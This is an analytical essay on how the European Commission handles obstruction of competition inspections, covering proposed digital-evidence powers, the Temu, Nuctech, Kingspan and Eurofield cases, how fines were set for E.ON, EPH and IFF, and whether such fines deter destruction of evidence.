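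A large company may have helpdesks in several countries, some run by contractors, and any of their staff might reset a password without knowing about the inspection. A warning attached to the blocked account would be safer than a message passed from person to person. Inspectors can also ask for a "litigation hold", a function in many email systems that keeps messages even if the user deletes them. The European Commission's current explanatory note includes this measure. The hold still depends on an administrator leaving it switched on, and a hold on the company's email doesn't preserve WhatsApp messages on a phone, which the employee under suspicion controls until they hand the phone over.

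### Proposed new powers for digital evidence

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003 partly because of problems like these. Its *EU Antitrust procedural rules* lists digitalisation as one of the changes that have tested tools "designed for paper-based investigations". McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids* notes that the inspection powers still depend on entering premises, while staff increasingly work from home and keep files in the cloud.

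Between July and October 2025 the Commission consulted on preservation orders, remote inspections and a power to summon people to compulsory interviews. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to the member states, reports submissions from 82 stakeholders. The 21 national competition authorities among them broadly supported the new investigative powers. Most of the others were companies, business associations and lawyers, who generally wanted safeguards to go with any new power.

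The Commission's proposal was originally due in the third quarter of 2026 but has been delayed. Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (June 2026), a report on a conference with a Commission official on the panel, gives the first half of 2027 as the new date for the draft. McCann FitzGerald had expected new rules to take effect in 2028 at the earliest, but that estimate assumed the original date. Nobody outside the Commission has had a draft text to comment on, so the debate so far has been about options in a consultation paper.

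#### Preservation orders

A preservation order would be a formal decision requiring a company to keep specified digital or physical information intact. The Commission could adopt one independently of an inspection. At present, companies have a general duty to preserve evidence and must work out for themselves which data it covers.

Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*, which reviews the Commission's summary of the replies, describes a split over whether the power is needed. Opponents argued that case law already obliges companies to preserve evidence, and that guidance on this duty would be enough. They worried about the cost of changing IT systems, orders that grow wider over time, and data held outside the EU. Some respondents predicted that companies would keep far more than necessary for fear of a fine, or end up in breach despite acting in good faith. Mayer Brown objects that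 a company cannot easily put all its data on hold.

Supporters replied that an order is less intrusive than an unannounced inspection, and that it would tell the company exactly what to keep. It could also allow the Commission to collect less data at the start. Even supporters wanted orders to be proportionate, limited in time and subject to review. Most respondents thought the orders would improve legal certainty or leave it unchanged, but a majority expected them to increase costs and administrative burden.

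Both sides seem partly right. An order would have added little at EPH or IFF, where the companies already had a duty to preserve evidence and people broke it anyway. If the Commission sent an order before an inspection, it would also lose the advantage of surprise, because the order would warn employees who might want to delete their messages. An order looks more useful against accidental loss, such as when a messaging system automatically deletes old chats. It could also make a later breach easier to prove, since the company could no longer claim that it did not know which data to keep. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends largely on how narrow the orders are.

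#### Remote inspections

The Commission also asked whether inspectors should be able to examine all of a company's business records remotely, wherever the data are stored. Some respondents thought this meant an entirely virtual inspection. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission has since clarified that the inspection need not be entirely virtual, and that inspectors might work at the Commission's offices with company representatives present. That would resemble the existing practice of finishing a search in Brussels.

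Companies were mainly concerned about their rights of defence. Most respondents who assessed the point expected inspections outside company premises to harm these rights. They asked for at least as much protection as in an on-site inspection, including a formal written decision, a clearly defined scope, the presence of outside lawyers and a complete record of what the inspectors did.

Mayer Brown distinguishes between searching a company's copy of its data and searching its live systems directly. A copy has fixed limits, and both sides can later check what was in it, whereas a live system changes constantly and may contain much that is irrelevant to the case. But a company may leave things out of the copy it makes. Direct access to EPH's server might have shown the inspectors that the director's email was arriving there but going no further. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission seems to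 prefer continuing an ordinary inspection in Brussels. It goes too far in saying of remote inspections that "Nobody wants them", since national authorities have supported the Commission's options on inspection powers, and McCann FitzGerald notes that some of them had begun to try remote inspections as early as 2021.

There is little evidence on cost. Respondents suggested that an inspection can cost a company up to €300,000 when the review continues at the Commission's premises. Some thought remote work would reduce travel and disrupt the business less, while others expected the same costs to arise elsewhere, for example in the IT department.

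Privacy may be easier to deal with. White & Case's *Personal devices, WhatsApp and Signal within reach* describes the safeguards in a case where the Commission had requested documents, including messages on personal devices. The companies were to encrypt documents containing sensitive personal data and send them separately, and a limited number of officials could review them in a virtual data room before anything went into the case file. Similar rules could cover a remote search, but the companies in that case were handing over the documents themselves. A remote inspection of a live system would let officials see personal material before anyone had separated it out, so the company would need a way to object during the search.

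## When does withholding or misstating information count as obstruction?

At E.ON, EPH and IFF, somebody lifted a seal, reset a password or deleted messages, whereas the Commission's charges against the online retailer Temu concern things the company allegedly failed to do.

From 2 to 5 December 2025, Commission officials inspected the Dublin offices of WhaleCo, the subsidiary through which the e-commerce group PDD Holdings runs Temu in the EU. Ireland's competition authority helped with the inspection but had no part in the later charges, according to Irish Legal News' *Temu accused of obstructing EU foreign subsides inspection in Dublin* (2026). The officials were looking for evidence under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR), which allows the Commission to act against non-EU government subsidies that distort competition in the EU. Before the FSR, EU rules restricted only subsidies from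 member states, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Temu 'obstructed EU inspection' in Dublin* (2026).

On 31 July 2026 the Commission sent PDD and WhaleCo a Statement of Grounds, which sets out its preliminary charges. According to *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*, Temu did not comply with "several basic requests". The Commission had asked for specific books and records, and for information about how Temu organises and manages its EU business and which IT systems it uses there. It describes such requests as customary at the start of an inspection, and says that without the answers it could not review sources that might matter to the main case.

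The Commission relies on the duty of active cooperation in Article 14 of the FSR. As under Regulation 1/2003, it can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for refusing to submit to an inspection or for producing incomplete records. In its announcement, the Commission mentions both grounds but does not match them to particular requests. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* notes that the FSR also allows periodic penalty payments at the same daily rate as Regulation 1/2003.

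Temu (2026) replied that it had "cooperated fully and complied with all the requests", and denied receiving any distorting subsidies. The two companies can now see the Commission's file and respond before it decides whether to fine them. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026, so the charges remain allegations. Temu's €200 million fine in May 2026 was from a separate case, about doing too little to stop sales of illegal products, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese online retailer Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating* (2026).

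### What counts as a complete answer?

To prove that a company withheld information, the Commission has to establish exactly what the inspectors asked for and how the company's answer fell short. It also matters whether the company had the information or could have obtained it. The rule on seals is simpler, although the evidence in the E.ON case took years to sort out.

The public accounts of the Temu case do not show whether Temu gave the inspectors nothing or gave them something they considered inadequate. Suppose inspectors ask how a business is organised, and the company hands over a chart of its Irish legal entities. The chart answers the question in one sense, but it would not help much if the people who set prices and approve payments work for another company in the group. The company and the inspectors could then sincerely disagree about whether it had complied. The best evidence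 would be a precise record of each request and reply, like the signed minutes at EPH.

Companies and the Commission are also likely to disagree about whether the requested information is relevant. Inspectors need an organisation chart and a list of IT systems to work out whose mailbox to search and where to find it, even though neither document is evidence of a subsidy. If a company could withhold such information because it considered it irrelevant, it would largely control where the inspectors looked. The Commission's position therefore seems strong on these two requests, provided that Temu did leave them unanswered. The request for specific records is harder to assess, because a company might reasonably argue that a particular set of accounts has nothing to do with the subject of the inspection.

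A company can challenge the inspection decision in court, but it is less clear whether it can separately challenge the inspectors' later demands. The General Court explored this question at a hearing about 21 mailboxes belonging to the Chinese scanner manufacturer Nuctech, as Crofts (2026) reports in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*.

### When the data are in China

The Nuctech case is the closest guide to what happens when a subsidiary says that another part of its group holds the information. In April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries under the FSR and asked for several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens whose email was on the parent company's servers in China. They argued that only the parent could respond to the request, and that complying could expose the group to criminal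 penalties under Chinese law. The Commission maintained its request and asked the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes.

The subsidiaries asked the court to suspend the inspection decision, but the president of the General Court refused in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). He reasoned that if the Commission could not ask for data held abroad, companies in the EU would have an incentive to store their data abroad. He also found that the subsidiaries had poorly explained their claim that they had no access to the emails. They had not said, for example, that they were unable to open them from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They had not shown that the Chinese criminal provisions covered the emails or that they had sought permission to transfer them, nor had they suggested a lawful alternative.

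Nuctech later said that the EU's top court had rejected its appeal, according to Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*. These were interim rulings, so they did not finally decide whether the Commission was entitled to the mailboxes. But the president's reasoning suggests that it is sensible to ask whether the company can obtain the data, and to expect a proper explanation if it says it cannot. The Commission can infer little about a company's motives from the location of its servers. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* describes global hosting of this kind as standard for many multinational groups.

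The General Court heard the main case in April 2026, and the case was still pending in June. Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over data "under duress" despite the risk of breaking Chinese law. The judges asked whether Nuctech's IT arrangements might undermine enforcement of the FSR, as Crofts (2026) reports in *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*.

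The conflict between EU and Chinese law has since become sharper. In May 2026 China declared the Nuctech investigation an unlawful exercise of jurisdiction outside the EU's territory and prohibited anyone from complying with the EU's measures or helping to carry them out. In August it issued a similar order about the Commission's investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com, in which the Commission had demanded information from banks in China, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026). In 2024 Nuctech's subsidiaries could not show that Chinese law prevented them from complying. A company covered by one of these orders could show this much more easily, but it might still face a fine, because the president of the General Court also held that the validity of the Commission's measures depends on EU law, not Chinese law. Such a company would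 have to break one law or the other, and any refusal to comply with the Commission would be deliberate and open, unlike losing a file through carelessness.

Temu has not publicly argued that it was unable to obtain some data. If Temu did, the Commission could point out that it had charged PDD as well as WhaleCo. Showing that the staff in Dublin did not know the answers would probably not be enough if they could have asked someone elsewhere in the group who did.

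### False and incomplete answers outside inspections

The Commission has also fined several companies for giving it incorrect information in writing. The largest of these fines have come from merger reviews, in which the Commission depends heavily on what the merging companies tell it about their markets.

In October 2026 the Commission fined the Irish building materials group Kingspan €40 million for giving incorrect and misleading information about its planned purchase of a Slovenian rival, Trimo, according to The Irish Times' *Kingspan faces €40m fine over abandoned deal for Slovenian rival* (2026). The fine falls under the EU Merger Regulation, which sets its own cap of 1% of turnover on fines for such breaches. The Commission imposed it even though Kingspan had already abandoned the deal. The law firm Noerr's *EU merger control* points out that the Commission does not have to show that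 the information affected the outcome of the review.

Noerr lists earlier fines of €110 million on Meta in 2017, €52 million on General Electric in 2019 and €7.5 million on the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich in 2021. The Commission also charged the American investment firm KKR on 19 October 2026 with giving incorrect or misleading information when it bought Telecom Italia's fixed-line network, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses US firm of misleading data in key telecom merger probe* (2026). That charge, like those against Temu, is preliminary.

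Unlike Kingspan, which was fined for what it told the Commission, the French company Eurofield was fined for leaving information out. In June 2023 the Commission sent Eurofield a simple request for information as part of an investigation into synthetic turf. It compared the reply with documents it had collected during inspections and suspected something was missing. In October it told Eurofield about its concerns and asked again, this time by a formal decision that made a complete answer compulsory. The second reply was also incomplete.

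On 8 September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield and its former parent, Unanime Sport, about €172,000 for an incomplete reply to an information request. This was the first such fine in an antitrust case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*. The Commission used Article 23(1)(b) of Regulation 1/2003, which also caps fines at 1% of turnover. It started from 0.3% of the companies' combined turnover and took off 30% because they had admitted liability and cooperated, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS around €172,000*. These figures imply a combined turnover of about €82 million and a maximum fine of about €820,000.

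It is much easier to prove that a statement is false than that a reply is incomplete. The Commission can compare a statement with the company's internal documents or with what other firms in the market say. To discover an omission, it needs another source that shows what is missing. It had one in the Eurofield case because it had already inspected companies in the industry, but it still did not find everything. Once Eurofield and Unanime Sport began to cooperate, they handed over the documents that the Commission had identified as missing and further information that it had not known about.

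Inspectors verifying an AI developer's compliance would face the same difficulty. If they asked for a list of its large training runs, they would need a separate record, perhaps of its chip use, to tell whether the list was complete.

### Could a company be fined for an honest mistake?

Negligence is enough for a fine under Regulation 1/2003, the Merger Regulation and the FSR. In principle, a company that did not intend to hide anything can therefore be fined if it searched carelessly or misread a question it should have checked. This is a reasonable worry for companies that have to answer long requests by a deadline.

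When the Commission charged Kingspan in 2024, the company said it had always tried to supply all the necessary information quickly, according to The Irish Times' *Kingspan 'misled' investigators on Trimo deal, European Commission alleges* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, answered that merger reviews could remain fast and effective only if companies supplied accurate and complete information. Her point is reasonable, but fast reviews also leave companies less time to check their answers.

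The Commission gave a fuller answer in the Eurofield case, saying that companies must prepare their replies with "utmost care" and that Eurofield could have asked for clarification if it was unsure what the request covered. This is convincing here because the Commission had warned Eurofield about its first reply, and the company made no enquiries before sending a second incomplete one. It would be less convincing against a company that had received no warning. "Utmost care" appears to be a standard that a company might fail by missing one folder in an otherwise sensible search. Eurofield accepted liability, so it did not test the standard in court. The Commission also concluded only that the breach was "at least" negligent, so it did not have to decide whether Eurofield had left the documents out on purpose.

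A company can partly protect itself by disclosing what it has not provided. The law firm Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025) advises clients to clear up any ambiguity with the Commission and explain any gaps in their answers. A reply that admits to a gap is still incomplete, but it does not mislead anyone, and the Commission can ask for the rest. It would also be hard to call a company careless if it had pointed out the gap itself. The advice applies to national regulators too. Debevoise reports that Italy fined Ryanair €1.3 million in July 2025 for inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information, and that the UK fined Keysight Technologies £25,000 that April for not fully complying with an information notice.

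Staff are under more time pressure during an inspection and may have to answer questions without preparation. But the inspectors are in the building, so anyone who does not understand a request can ask them to explain it. Regulation 1/2003 also gives the company time to correct wrong answers from staff not authorised to speak for it.

Time pressure would be a weak excuse for most of what the Commission alleges against Temu. The inspection lasted four days, which should be enough time for a large retailer to explain how its European business is organised and which IT systems it uses. The alleged failures also cover several requests, which makes a single misunderstanding less likely. Temu might have a better excuse for the missing records if the inspectors asked for many of them or asked late in the visit, but neither side has said publicly when the requests came or how much they covered.

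## How does the Commission decide the size of the fine?

If the Commission concludes that Temu obstructed the inspection in Dublin, it can choose any fine up to 1% of turnover, and it has published no formula that would let Temu calculate the amount in advance. The same applies to companies inspected under Regulation 1/2003. Under Article 23(3), the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, but the regulation does not set the weight of either.

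The Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines cover penalties for the cartel or abuse itself, not for obstruction. In its 2014 EPH judgment, the General Court noted that there were still no guidelines for procedural fines, and the Commission's summary of its 2024 decision against IFF cites none.

The Commission has not committed itself to a method, so it does not have to state a starting amount or say how much each factor raised or lowered the fine. It only has to explain its reasons clearly enough for the company to understand them and for a court to review them. EPH and its subsidiary complained that they could not tell how the Commission had arrived at €2.5 million, but the court ruled that the Commission did not have to show them the calculation.

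### What raises and lowers the amount

In the E.ON, EPH and IFF cases, the Commission treated obstruction as serious by nature, so differences in gravity depend on the details of each case. For IFF, it considered what kind of information the employee had deleted, how senior he was and whether he had acted on purpose. The Commission also held it against IFF that the inspectors had to discover the deletion themselves. For EPH, it stressed that electronic records are easier to manipulate than paper, and for E.ON, that nobody had yet listed the documents in the sealed room.

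Duration is hard to apply to an act that takes a few seconds. The Commission called IFF's deletion "instantaneous" and did not increase the fine for duration. In the EPH case, it reasoned that the longer an account stayed open or emails were diverted, the greater the risk of tampering. The companies in that case objected that duration should not count for a procedural breach, but the General Court found no such exception in Article 23(3).

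The Commission has given companies little credit for breaking the rules through negligence rather than intentionally. One of the two incidents at EPH was negligent, but the Commission decided that this did not make the infringement less serious. In the E.ON case, the General Court refused to treat negligence as a mitigating circumstance, partly because the regulation allows fines for both negligent and intentional breaches. Advocate General Bot objected that this explains why the Commission could fine E.ON, but not how much E.ON should pay. He added that the Commission's own guidelines on cartel fines count negligence in a company's favour. He seems right, because if both kinds of breach can be fined, only the amount can reflect the difference between them.

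A company's size affects the fine mainly through the percentage of turnover. EPH asked for a lower fine because it was small and new and did little cross-border business. The General Court replied that a ceiling tied to turnover already takes size into account. The court also rejected inexperience as an excuse, because outside competition lawyers were at EPH's offices from the afternoon of the second day, when emails to the director were still not reaching his inbox. E.ON's legal expertise counted against it.

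The Commission also wants the fine to be high enough that a company cannot gain by destroying evidence and paying the fine for obstruction instead of the one for the cartel. This aim supports a larger fine but does not determine the amount.

### The four inspection fines compared

The European Commission lists the share of turnover for each of its separate fines for obstructing an inspection under the 1% ceiling:

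| Company | Year | Act | Intent or negligence | Fine | Share of turnover | Reduction for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | 2008 | Broken seal | At least negligent | €38 million | 0.14% | None |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | 2011 | Broken seal | Unintentional, according to the companies | €8 million | 0.065% | Yes, no percentage published |
| EPH and EP Investment Advisors | 2012 | Reopened email account and diverted emails | One negligent act, one intentional | €2.5 million | 0.25% | Limited, no percentage stated |
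| IFF | 2024 | Deleted WhatsApp messages | Intentional | €15.9 million | 0.15% | 50% |

None of these companies paid much more than a quarter of the maximum fine. Based on the shares of turnover they paid, the maximum was about €271 million for E.ON Energie, €123 million for Suez, €10 million for EPH and €106 million for IFF. EPH's fine was the smallest in euros but the largest as a share of turnover.

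EPH complained about this in court, arguing that a broken seal was a more obvious and serious breach than its own. The General Court answered that both kinds of breach leave inspectors unsure whether the evidence is complete, and that EPH's case involved two acts, one of them deliberate. It added that the Commission may raise the level of fines at any time, within the limits of the regulation, if competition policy requires it. Earlier fines therefore don't reliably predict later ones.

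E.ON Energie, which contested almost everything, paid a slightly smaller share of its turnover than IFF, which admitted the breach on the spot. Before the discount, IFF's rate was more than twice E.ON's, and would have meant a fine of about €81 million for E.ON. The IFF employee had acted on purpose, and the Commission took into account that E.ON's case was the first under the rule on seals.

The two seal cases are harder to compare. As a share of turnover, Suez's fine was less than half of E.ON's. If cooperation explained the whole difference, the discount would have been about 54%, close to what IFF received, but this is a guess because other circumstances may also have mattered. The Commission also based E.ON's percentage on the subsidiary's turnover alone, and the €38 million fine would be a smaller share of the whole group's turnover.

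### How the Commission calculated IFF's fine

The Commission has published a full calculation for only one of the four decisions, the one against IFF. According to the Commission's summary, IFF's turnover in 2023 was €10,615 million, so the fine could not exceed €106.15 million. The Commission considered 0.3% of turnover, or about €31.8 million, appropriate for a breach of this gravity. It added nothing for duration and took off 50% for cooperation. That left 0.15%, or €15.92 million, which it rounded to €15.9 million.

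Anyone can check these steps except the choice of 0.3%. The Commission explained why the breach was very serious, but those reasons would support 0.2% or 0.5% just as well. Each tenth of a percentage point added €10.6 million to IFF's fine before the discount.

The Commission also started from 0.3% for Eurofield in 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Avoiding risks when responding to competition authority information requests*. This may be becoming the usual starting point, though two cases are too few to tell. If so, it is a rather blunt one, because it doesn't separate deliberate obstruction from carelessness. The IFF employee deleted messages deliberately, whereas Eurofield may only have been careless.

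### E.ON's challenge and the courts' power to change the fine

E.ON argued that the €38 million fine was disproportionate. It repeated two of its objections to the finding itself: the Commission had not shown that anyone had opened the door, and it had used a seal past its shelf life. E.ON compared the old seal to a Commission communication in *Suiker Unie* (1975), a sugar industry case. In that case, the Court of Justice disregarded one practice when it set the fines, because the communication might have led companies to believe that the practice was lawful.

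The General Court, which heard the case first, could have changed the amount itself. When a company challenges most other Commission decisions, the EU courts can only decide whether the decision is lawful. But for competition fines, the EU treaties and Article 31 of Regulation 1/2003 give the General Court "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can replace the Commission's assessment with its own and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Bot explained that neither the Commission's calculations nor its guidelines bind the court, which may use another method even if this raises the fine. An appeal therefore carries some risk of a higher fine, although the General Court left the fines on both E.ON and EPH unchanged.

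This power makes up for the Commission's unusual combination of roles, since it investigates a company, brings the charges and imposes the penalty. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, this arrangement is compatible with the right to a fair trial only if a court can later re-examine the facts, the law and the penalty.

In 2010 the General Court upheld the €38 million fine, citing E.ON's size, the seriousness of breaking a seal, and the need to ensure that doing so would never be worthwhile. Bot considered this reasoning inadequate. On four of the six points in its assessment, the court had expressly referred to the Commission's own reasoning, and he doubted that it had formed an independent view of the amount.

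He was also troubled that neither the Commission's decision nor the judgment stated E.ON Energie's turnover. The Commission had said only that the fine was 0.14% of turnover, which implies a turnover of about €27.1 billion. The company's annual report for 2005 gave €23.2 billion, and at the hearing the company put that year's figure at €25 billion. The choice of year may explain part of the gap, since the Commission did not set the fine until 2008.

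Bot proposed that the Court of Justice set the judgment aside and send the question of the fine's amount back to the General Court. He did not conclude that the fine was too high, and thought the missing figures might support it, because the fine was far below the 1% ceiling. The fine for the suspected infringement could have reached €2.7 billion, which in his view showed how much E.ON might have gained by breaking the seal and taking the documents.

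Five months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine. The appeal was limited to points of law, so the Court could replace the General Court's figure only if it was "excessive to the point of being disproportionate", not simply because another figure seemed fairer.

The court relied on its view that a broken seal does enough damage by itself to make the infringement serious. It treated the 0.14% figure as established because E.ON had never disputed it. The court rejected the comparison with *Suiker Unie* because the General Court had found that the seal's age did not affect how it worked. E.ON would have had no reason to object to the label even if it had known the date.

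On deterrence, the court argued that a company which removes evidence might escape a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, and that nobody can rule this out once somebody has broken a seal. On Bot's figures, €38 million was about 1.4% of the fine that E.ON Energie might have avoided, which is hard to call excessive, even for a negligent breach. But the argument justifies a large fine by what someone might have done in the room, which the Commission did not have to prove.

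The turnover discrepancy would probably not have changed the result, because the fine was only 0.16% of even the lowest of the three turnover figures. Bot's opinion is more convincing as a criticism of how the General Court reviewed the fine than as a reason to lower it. If the General Court mainly checks the Commission's reasons, and the Court of Justice mainly checks the General Court's judgment for legal errors, then perhaps no judge ever considers what the right amount would be. The Court of Justice also did not address Bot's objection about whether negligence should reduce a fine.

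The General Court took much the same approach to EPH two years later. It answered the companies' arguments one by one and found the fine proportionate, but did not calculate an amount itself.

### Should the Commission publish a tariff?

Companies can reasonably complain that the amounts are unpredictable. Before the IFF decision, a company charged with obstruction had only three percentages to go by, ranging from 0.065% to 0.25% of turnover. For a group with a turnover of €10 billion, that means a fine of anywhere from €6.5 million to €25 million. When the Commission does not publish a starting rate or a discount, it is also hard to check whether it treated two companies alike. Bot could not even confirm the turnover behind E.ON's percentage.

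The argument against a fixed tariff is that companies could calculate in advance whether obstruction was worthwhile. If the fine for deleting messages were always 0.3% of turnover, a company with incriminating messages could compare that with the fine for the cartel and decide whether deletion was worth the risk. Uncertainty about the fine makes this calculation harder. Without a tariff, the Commission can also raise fines if obstruction becomes more common.

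But companies can already make this calculation roughly, because they know their own turnover and the maximum fines for obstruction and for a cartel. A company that would destroy evidence even if fined the full 1% doesn't need a tariff to decide. The pricing argument also doesn't apply to careless breaches, such as forgetting to brief the IT department, because companies don't commit them deliberately.

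The Commission's practice in cartel cases weakens the argument further. Companies have much more money at stake in those cases, yet the Commission has published guidelines on how it sets the fines. It could do the same for obstruction without fixing the exact fine in advance, for example by publishing a range of starting rates, the factors that move a case up or down within it, and the usual discounts. It could keep the option of fining up to 1% for organised destruction of evidence. It also wouldn't need to wait for the revision of Regulation 1/2003, since it adopted the 2006 guidelines itself.

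This would probably weaken deterrence only slightly and make the fines easier to review. The IFF decision is a step in that direction. Even without guidelines, it would be a modest improvement if the Commission committed to stating the starting rate and the discount in every decision.

### Is a discount for admitting obstruction justified?

The Commission cut IFF's fine by 50% for two reasons. On the day of the inspection, IFF admitted the deletion and helped to restore the messages. A year later it joined a cooperation procedure, which the Commission modelled on cartel settlements and had never used in an obstruction case before. The two sides first reached a common understanding of the charges and the likely range of fines. On 29 April 2024 IFF formally accepted liability and a maximum fine, and in May it confirmed that the Commission's formal charges matched what it had accepted. Companies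 have no right to this procedure and don't have to take part in it.

The procedure saved a lot of time. The Commission fined IFF fifteen weeks after opening the obstruction case. The same stage took more than 22 months for EPH, which contested the charges, and required two sets of charges and two hearings. But a quick decision about the obstruction does not recover evidence for the main case, so it seems a weak reason for a large discount.

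Help with restoring data is a better reason for a discount, because deleted messages can become harder to recover as time passes. An employee who panics and deletes his messages is unlikely to be thinking about the company's fine, but a discount gives the managers who find out afterwards more reason to help the inspectors instead of hiding the deletion.

There are two objections. First, IFF already had a duty to cooperate, and in the EPH case the General Court refused to give credit for cooperation that went no further than this duty. Second, IFF confessed only after the inspectors had found the deletion, when denying it would have been hard. The General Court was unimpressed by similar timing at EPH. But the EPH companies also later questioned the minutes that their head of IT had signed, which may explain why their cooperation earned them less.

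The inspectors could not be sure that they had recovered every relevant message at IFF, so some evidence may still have been missing when the Commission halved the fine. A generous discount could also appeal to managers who organise a deletion themselves, because the company keeps its secret if the inspectors miss the deletion and can otherwise confess and pay half the fine. At IFF's starting rate, half the fine would be 0.15% of turnover, compared with up to 10% for the cartel the company was trying to hide.

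Eurofield received a smaller discount, 30%, although it eventually volunteered more information than the Commission had known to ask for. This may be because it started cooperating late. Cooperating quickly during an inspection is worth rewarding, but so is providing evidence that the Commission would not otherwise have found.

Some reduction for IFF was justified because the company helped to restore the messages the same day, but 50% looks generous for a confession that came after the inspectors had caught the deletion. It leaves little room to offer more to a company that reports a deletion before anyone discovers it, which would help the inspectors much more. The Commission could keep the largest discounts for such companies and give only a small one for accepting liability later. It could also make most of the reduction depend on how much of the evidence its specialists can show they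 have recovered, so that a company gets a smaller reduction if it is unclear whether everything was recovered.

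## Do these fines deter obstruction, and would other sanctions do better?

The Commission and the General Court both want obstruction fines to be high enough that destroying evidence is never profitable. Whether the actual fines achieve this depends on what a company gains by obstructing an inspection, how likely it is to be fined, and how large the fine would be. Nobody knows these numbers for any real case, but simple arithmetic shows how large the fines would have to be.

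### When obstruction pays

Most economic work on deterrence builds on Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. A higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment lowers the expected gain, so fewer people offend.

Obstruction is an unusual offence because the reward is a lower chance of punishment for something else. Call the fine in the main case F. The company has a chance p0 of paying it if it cooperates with the inspectors, and a lower chance p1 if it obstructs them. Call the fine for obstruction f, and the chance that the company has to pay it q. A company that cooperates expects to pay p0 × F, and one that obstructs expects to pay p1 × F + q × f. Obstruction is therefore cheaper when:

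(p0 − p1) × F > q × f

The left side is what the company expects to save in the main case, and the right side is what it expects to pay for the obstruction.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a cartel fine of €500 million. Its chance of paying is 50% if it cooperates and 30% if it destroys some messages, so destroying them lowers its expected cartel fine by €100 million. It also has a 50% chance of paying a fine for destroying them. If that fine is the maximum of 1% of turnover, or €100 million, the expected penalty for obstruction is €50 million. At 0.15% of turnover, the rate IFF paid, the expected penalty is €7.5 million.

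So this company would gain by destroying the messages even if it expected the maximum fine. The fine would have to reach €200 million, or 2% of turnover, for the expected penalty to equal the gain. At IFF's rate, the company would gain even if the Commission were certain to punish it, because it would lose €15 million to save €100 million. It would also gain if destroying the messages lowered the chance of the cartel fine by only 2 percentage points.

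The maximum cartel fine is ten times the maximum obstruction fine, and this gap matters more than the invented probabilities. Even a company certain to pay the maximum obstruction fine saves money on average if obstruction cuts its chance of the maximum cartel fine by more than 10 percentage points. Customers may also sue cartel members for damages, which gives a company more reason to destroy evidence.

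Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment affects offenders more than its severity, although he found no theory that explained why. In the formula, the two matter equally, since doubling either q or f doubles the expected penalty. But q cannot rise above 100%, so better detection alone can't make up for a very low fine.

### Recovered messages, informants and frightened employees

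The formula often overstates the appeal of obstruction, partly because inspectors may recover what the company destroyed, as they largely did at IFF. Suppose the invented company's chance of a cartel fine falls from 50% to 30% if nobody notices the deletion, but stays at 50% if the inspectors notice it and restore everything. The average chance is then 40%, and the gain from deleting the messages falls from €100 million to €50 million. This smaller gain equals the expected penalty at the 1% ceiling but is still far more than €7.5 million.

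Inspectors who discover a deletion may also search harder. If this raised the chance of a cartel fine to 70% whenever they noticed a deletion, the average chance would be 50%, the same as if the company had cooperated. The company would then gain nothing by deleting evidence, even without an obstruction fine. How inspectors respond to obstruction may therefore matter more than the fine for it.

Destroying a company's own copy of evidence is also less useful if someone else might produce another. The IFF employee had exchanged his messages with a competitor, so deleting them from his phone did not remove the competitor's copy. In a cartel, that competitor may have good reason to hand it over, because the Commission's leniency programme can spare the first member to come forward from any fine. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico makes the same point in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) about employees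 and conspirators, who may secretly keep documents to bargain with prosecutors later.

A company may also worry about its reputation with customers and with the officials who will handle its next merger. This worry probably deters some obstruction, but its effect is hard to separate from the embarrassment of being under investigation.

An employee may want to delete messages even when the company doesn't want him to and could lose a great deal as a result. The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the employee may be thinking about his own job. He doesn't pay the fine, and his employer may dismiss him if it learns from the messages that he fixed prices. Doubling the company's fine would affect him only indirectly, through training, supervision and the threat of discipline.

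Fines are much better suited to deterring careless breaches than deliberate ones. If posting a guard outside a sealed room reduces the chance of a broken seal by only one in a thousand, a company facing a €15 million fine saves €15,000 on average, which is probably more than the guard costs for one night. The same is true of a few phone calls to the IT helpdesk. Carelessness brings a company no planned benefit, so a fine only has to exceed the cost of taking care. Even the modest fines the Commission has imposed should be enough, provided managers know about them.

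### Punishing a cover-up can encourage a better one

If deliberate obstruction is profitable at current fine levels, one response is to raise the fine. Becker's approach seems to favour this, because fines cost little to impose while detection is expensive. Sanchirico objects that offenders also spend money on avoiding detection, and spend more as the penalty rises.

He calls this the "detection avoidance principle". A higher fine for price-fixing discourages price-fixing, but gives companies that still fix prices a stronger reason to destroy the evidence. A fine for destroying evidence discourages that too, but gives companies that still do it a stronger reason to conceal the destruction, and the same is true of each further penalty.

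Suppose the invented company could lower its chance of an obstruction fine from 50% to 20% by also wiping the log files and coaching its staff. This would be worth €4.5 million to the company if it expected any fine to be €15 million, and €30 million if it expected the 1% ceiling of €100 million. At the ceiling, its expected penalty would fall from €50 million to €20 million.

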